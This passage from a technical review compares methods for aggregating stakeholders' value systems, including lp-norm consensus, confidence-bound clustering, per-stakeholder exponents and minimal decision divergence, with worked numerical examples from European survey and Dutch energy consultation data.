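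Constraints on the consensus can slow its approach to the p = ∞ solution. Marano and colleagues show that the rate is still 1/p or better if that solution is "strongly unique", meaning that the largest residual grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Without this condition, they construct a curved set of permitted answers for which the approach is arbitrarily slow. The usual constraints on value weights are not curved, since they only require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1.

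### A test on the largest residual

Someone who raises p wants to protect the stakeholders who are furthest from the consensus, so a limit point could be based on how well they are protected. One such test takes the smallest p for which

largest residual at p ≤ (1 + δ) · U_∞

where U_∞ is the smallest possible largest residual and δ is a tolerance, such as 5%. Multiplying everyone's influence by the same number or copying every stakeholder has no effect on the test. It also works when there are many equally good consensuses at p = ∞, because they all have the same largest residual.

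For Georgia under population influence, U_∞ is 0.360. The published residuals are 38% above it at p = 1, 24% at p = 2 and 16% at p = 3, so no finite exponent in the published table gives a residual within 10% of U_∞. The table below extends the calculation to other exponents, using the published entries for all 34 countries and approximate populations. The figures for the Dutch ranks are extrapolated from the published positions.

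| Smallest p that passes | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| European preferences, equal influence | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| European preferences, influence by population | about 6 | about 13 | about 50 |
| Dutch ranks | about 13 | about 25 | about 120 |
| Dutch judgements | 29 | 57 | 280 |

The published limits for the European preferences (6) and the Dutch ranks (13) correspond to a tolerance of roughly 10%. At the published limit for the Dutch judgements (15), the largest residual is still 19% too high. The same relative fall in U_p can therefore affect the people at the extremes quite differently.

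A general bound is available for anyone who wants to choose p before seeing the data. From an inequality that Marano and colleagues use in a proof, the largest residual at p is at most

(N/m)^(1/p) · U_∞

where N is the total influence and m is the smallest influence of any stakeholder. We can apply this to each entry separately. For 34 countries with equal influence, it guarantees a residual within 10% of the minimum from p = 37, and for 795 participants from p = 71. These numbers are cautious, since the European preferences pass at p = 3. The bound also holds with constraints, as long as the set of permitted answers is convex.

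Like U_∞, the test only covers the entry with the largest residual. Running the test on every entry fixes this, comparing the largest residual there with half of that entry's spread and taking the highest resulting p.

The midrange gives the egalitarian consensus without any search over p, so finding that consensus doesn't require a limit point. The test is more useful to someone who has chosen a moderate exponent for other reasons. For example, with influence by population and p = 3, they could report that the most distant country is 16% further from the consensus preference than it has to be.

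## Formulations that drop the single group or the single p

Every exponent gives one consensus for everybody. If the stakeholders form two groups with very different views, any p above 1 puts the consensus between them, at a position nobody holds. Friends 1 and 4 from the travel example are an extreme case. Friend 1 scores the private car 7 and car sharing 1 under every value, and Friend 4 does the opposite. With equal influence, every consensus score is 4 at every finite p above 1, so the two ways of travelling tie, although both friends have a clear favourite.

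Liscio and colleagues warned in 2023 that people may cluster around several consensuses, and that a single consensus might represent none of them. The gun example from Abia and colleagues shows that this can happen even when people rank the values alike. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues point out that some people may not want to take part, or may want to reject the result, and that the ℓp method allows neither.

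### Groups with their own value systems

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues look for several agreements instead of one. Each stakeholder has two confidence bounds, which limit how far a group's judgements and value weights may be from their own. A solution divides the stakeholders into groups and gives each group a value system within every member's bounds.

Many divisions satisfy this definition. For example, putting each person in their own group, with their own value system, always does. The outcome therefore depends on the algorithm that forms the groups and on what it maximises within each one.

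For judgements, stakeholder i's utility is

u_i(J) = − Σ_j Σ_k [ (J(j, k) − J_i(j, k)) / (1 − v_ij) ]²

where J is the group's judgement matrix and v_ij is the weight that stakeholder i gives to value j. The utility for value weights has the same form. Maximising the sum of these utilities is the ℓp problem at p = 2, except that each stakeholder's influence now varies from value to value and equals 1/(1 − v_ij)². People have more influence on the values they care about most.

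The four friends' scores for the safety of the private car show the effect:

| | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Friend 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Value weight of safety | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Influence on this entry | 1.56 | 6.25 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

If all four were in one group, the agreed score would be about 3.05, compared with a plain average of 3.5, because Friend 2 counts four times as much as Friend 1.

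A country's influence grows without limit as one of its value weights approaches 1. In the European data, Georgia gives religiosity a weight of 0.94, so its influence on that weight is 1/0.06², or about 278. Summed over both values, Georgia's influence is about 35 times that of a country that splits its weights evenly. The consensus of these two countries alone would give religiosity a weight of about 0.93. The method adds up utilities as a utilitarian would, but it gives great influence to anyone who puts almost all their weight on one value.

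### How the groups form

The algorithm is decentralised, which means that stakeholders (or software acting for them) exchange value systems directly and no central server collects them all. It works as follows:

1. Each stakeholder starts from their own value system and links to everyone whose value system is within both parties' bounds.
2. In each round, everyone moves their current value system a little towards those of the people they are linked to, and a little back towards their own original.
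3. If a move leads off the scale, or to value weights that don't add up to 1, the algorithm replaces the result with the nearest permitted one.
4. Everyone drops links to people who are now too far away and adds links to people who have come close enough.
5. The pull towards the original shrinks from round to round, so people who remain linked, directly or through others, end up at the same value system.

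The groups are the sets of people who are still connected at the end. Under standard conditions on the step sizes and the links, each group's common value system maximises the sum of its members' utilities. The third step is necessary even though the exponent is 2, because averaging value weights preserves their sum only if each person's influence is the same for every value. The four friends' weights, averaged with the influences above, would add up to 1.14.

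The algorithm doesn't fully enforce the bounds, because step 4 compares people's current value systems with each other but not with their own originals. Suppose five stakeholders with the same value weights score an entry 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each has a bound of 1.5. Each is linked to the next, so they all draw together and finish at 2. The two at the ends are now 2 away from their original scores, more than they were willing to accept. Checking the distance from the original in each round would prevent this.

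### What the groups looked like

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues ran the method on the Dutch energy consultation, with 876 participants, and on the European survey, with 36 countries. They gave every stakeholder the same bound, set at the first, second or third quartile of the distances between all pairs of stakeholders, or at the maximum, rather than asking how far each was willing to move. The analyst therefore chooses the bound, as with p in the ℓp method.

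| Bound | Dutch groups | Average distance within groups (judgements, weights) | European groups | Average distance within groups (judgements, weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 0.29, 0.02 | 11 | 0.10, 0.02 |
| Second quartile | 8 | 0.84, 0.08 | 2 | 0.52, 0.16 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86, 0.12 | 1 | 0.84, 0.33 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47, 0.25 | – | – |

The distances in the first row may be misleadingly low. With the tightest bounds, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. A group of one has an internal distance of 0, so if the average counts every group equally, the large group looks more united than it is.

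The Dutch judgement matrices also seem to differ from those that Lera-Leri and colleagues combined. The average distance between two participants is 2.47 here, but it could be at most about 2.1 given the shares published in 2024. The two sets of Dutch results are therefore not directly comparable.

With two groups, the European countries split into a mainly Western group and a mainly Eastern one that also contains Italy and Portugal. The table compares each group's agreed judgements with the single consensus at p = 2 from the 2022 paper.

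| | Homosexual parenthood, religiosity | Divorce, religiosity | Homosexual parenthood, permissiveness | Divorce, permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | −0.62 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| Other group | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Single consensus, p = 2, equal influence | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.32 |

The two-camp objection arises in real data. The single consensus is close to 0 on divorce under religiosity and on homosexual parenthood under permissiveness, although the two groups are clearly on opposite sides.

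Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues assign the harsher judgements to the permissive group and say that the more religious countries judge both actions more favourably. The labels are probably swapped, since religious countries such as Georgia and Azerbaijan gave some of the harshest judgements in the survey.

For the Dutch data, they preferred the eight groups from the second quartile, to balance high utility with a manageable number of groups. They then ranked the six energy options for each group with TOPSIS. Every option came first, or tied for first, in at least one group. Becoming a major energy supplier was the sole favourite of two groups, although it received the fewest points on average. The rankings don't include group sizes, so a council can't tell whether these two groups represent hundreds of residents or a handful. Comparing each group's ranking with the points its members gave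 would be a useful check.

### The comparison with the ℓp consensus

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also calculated every stakeholder's utility under the ℓp consensus at p = 1 and p = ∞. In the Dutch data, p = 1 gave the widest range of utilities, including some very low ones. For the judgements, p = ∞ gave a narrow range, from −12.33 to −8, but most participants did better with the decentralised method. In the European data, splitting the countries into only two groups narrowed the range considerably.

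These results favour the new method partly because they are measured by the same utility that the groups maximise. That utility squares residuals, which puts the consensus at p = 1 at a disadvantage. A comparison with p = 2 would have been closer. Splitting a group can never lower the highest total utility its members can reach, since each part could keep the old agreement. With 876 groups of one, every utility would be 0, the highest possible. The total therefore can't be used to decide how many groups are worth having.

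The method's main drawback is that it doesn't give a single answer. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in areas where different groups dominate. That could work for some local projects, but the municipality as a whole can't both take the lead on energy and leave it to the market, so someone would still have to choose between the groups' value systems or combine them.

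The method also has no adjustable exponent, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues list a range of ethical principles as future work. The method's privacy advantage remains untested because everyone in the experiments could see everyone else's current value system.

### Choosing the number of groups

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also represents a society by several value systems, but it includes the number of groups in the objective. It assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean and differ in how much each value matters. A society then has one shared set of judgements and a separate set of value weights for each group.

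The method doesn't use an ℓp distance. It measures disagreement by discordance, the share of pairs of possible behaviours that two value systems rank differently. Two scores follow from it:

- representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between each person and their cluster's value system;
- conciseness is the discordance between the two most similar clusters.

The method looks for the clusters and weights that minimise

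(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

while keeping the shared judgements as close as possible to everyone's own. Adding a cluster usually improves representativeness, but a cluster that nearly duplicates another lowers conciseness. This gives the objective a reason to stop splitting, which the sum of utilities lacks. Since representativeness is an average over people, it is closest in spirit to p = 1, and nothing in the objective gives extra protection to the person whose cluster fits worst.

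In one test, 15 simulated firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs, using five value systems. The method found four clusters in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, and the clusters matched 96.8% of the agents' comparisons on average. In the other test, 28 simulated drivers held 14 value systems, which the method summarised in four to six clusters with 90.8% agreement. The agents were designed to share the same judgements, so these tests don't show what happens when people interpret a value in opposite ways, as in the gun example. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method can separate such people.

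### Letting stakeholders choose p

Another possibility is to keep one group but use several exponents. Lera-Leri and colleagues announced in 2024 that they planned to let each individual choose their own ethical principle before the aggregation, and expected to need new functions and software for it. Three of them had already published much of what is needed in 2023. In outline, Salas-Molina and colleagues minimise a sum of several distances, one for each chosen exponent:

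λ₁ U_{p₁} / c₁ + λ₂ U_{p₂} / c₂ + …

Each term contains everybody's residuals. The factor λ weights each exponent, for example by the number of people who chose it, and c rescales the distance. The sum is still convex, but in general we can no longer drop the p-th roots, so we can't solve for each entry separately.

Rescaling is necessary because U₁ is usually much larger than the others. Suppose that 90 people say 0 and 10 say 1. As the consensus x rises from 0 towards 0.5, U₁ grows by 80 per unit of x, while U_∞ falls by only 1. Without rescaling, the sum is smallest at x = 0, as if nobody had chosen p = ∞. Salas-Molina and colleagues found that p = 1 also dominated in the Swedish forest interviews until they rescaled the distances.

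Rescaling doesn't always give a unique solution. Suppose we divide each distance by the amount it changes between x = 0 and x = 0.5, which is 40 for U₁ and 0.5 for U_∞. If p = 1 and p = ∞ are equally important, the changes in the two rescaled distances cancel exactly, and every x from 0 to 0.5 is equally good. If p = 1 is slightly more important, the solution is x = 0, and if p = ∞ is, the solution is x = 0.5. Including an exponent strictly between 1 and ∞ would restore a unique solution.

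"Choosing your own p" could also mean that each stakeholder's exponent applies only to their own residual:

Σ_i w_i |x − t_i|^(p_i)

In this version, the result depends on the units of the scale, which is a flaw. The table shows how strongly a stakeholder pulls the consensus for the same disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and on a scale six times as wide.

| Stakeholder's exponent | Residual 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Residual 3 on a scale from 0 to 6 |
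|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 27 |

If everyone has the same exponent, changing the scale multiplies every pull by the same factor, so it has no effect on the consensus. Summing rescaled distances also prevents the scale from affecting the consensus.

Neither version makes the choice of p neutral. People with typical opinions have a reason to vote for p = 1 and people with unusual ones for p = ∞. If importance depends on the number of supporters, the majority decides how much protection the minority receives.

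### Communities first

Lera-Leri and colleagues also plan to detect communities of people with similar value systems, compute a consensus for each, and then combine these into one. The first two steps resemble the grouping of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues. The last step brings back the original objection, since the combined consensus may again lie between communities.

The result of the two steps generally differs from that of combining everyone at once. Take one community of six people who all say 0.1 and two communities of two people each, who say 0.8 and 0.9:

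| | Everyone at once | Communities with equal influence | Communities with influence by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| p = 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When communities are weighted by size, the two procedures always agree at p = 2, because the size-weighted mean of the community means is the overall mean. They agree at p = 1 here only because the members of each community hold identical views. Giving communities equal influence protects small ones, but it makes the result depend on how the detection algorithm divides people into communities.

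### Comparing decisions instead of numbers

Abia and colleagues object that Lera-Leri and colleagues designed their method without an application in mind and didn't study its formal properties. They concede that the method satisfies some classic properties of voting rules in very special cases, but these properties only concern merging preferences, and value systems also contain judgements.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, two residents are deciding whether to build a wind farm or do nothing. Doing nothing scores 0 under both values. An option's overall score is the sum of its judgements, each multiplied by the weight of the corresponding value.

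| | Weights (cost-effectiveness, landscape) | Judgements of the wind farm | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, −0.8 | 0.16 |
| Resident 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.8, 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Consensus, every finite p above 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2 |

Resident 1 thinks the farm saves money but spoils the view, and cares mostly about money. Resident 2 thinks it wastes money but protects the countryside from climate change, and cares mostly about the countryside. Both want the farm, yet the consensus is against it. As in the earlier example with three options, the method doesn't account for which opinions are held by the same person.

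Abia and colleagues propose minimal decision divergence. It still minimises a distance, with an exponent p applied to each person as a whole, but the distance is between the rankings of options that follow from two value systems. In the example, any value system that prefers the wind farm has a distance of 0 from both residents, so the method chooses the wind farm.

In the same example, very different value systems can lead to the same decision, so the distance alone doesn't determine which of them to publish as the community's values. A tie-break could choose the one closest to the residents' numbers.

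The optimisation also becomes harder because an option's score multiplies consensus weights by consensus judgements, which generally makes the problem non-convex. Abia and colleagues expect the amount of computation to grow with the number of options, and suggest using a sample of them if there are many. They have not yet offered an algorithm or data, and note that there is no evidence that the calculation is feasible.

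Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues describe their confidence bounds as an implementation of minimal decision divergence. But the bounds limit differences between numbers, and a small difference can still reverse a close decision. Implementing the principle directly would require bounds on how far a group's ranking of the options may differ from each member's.
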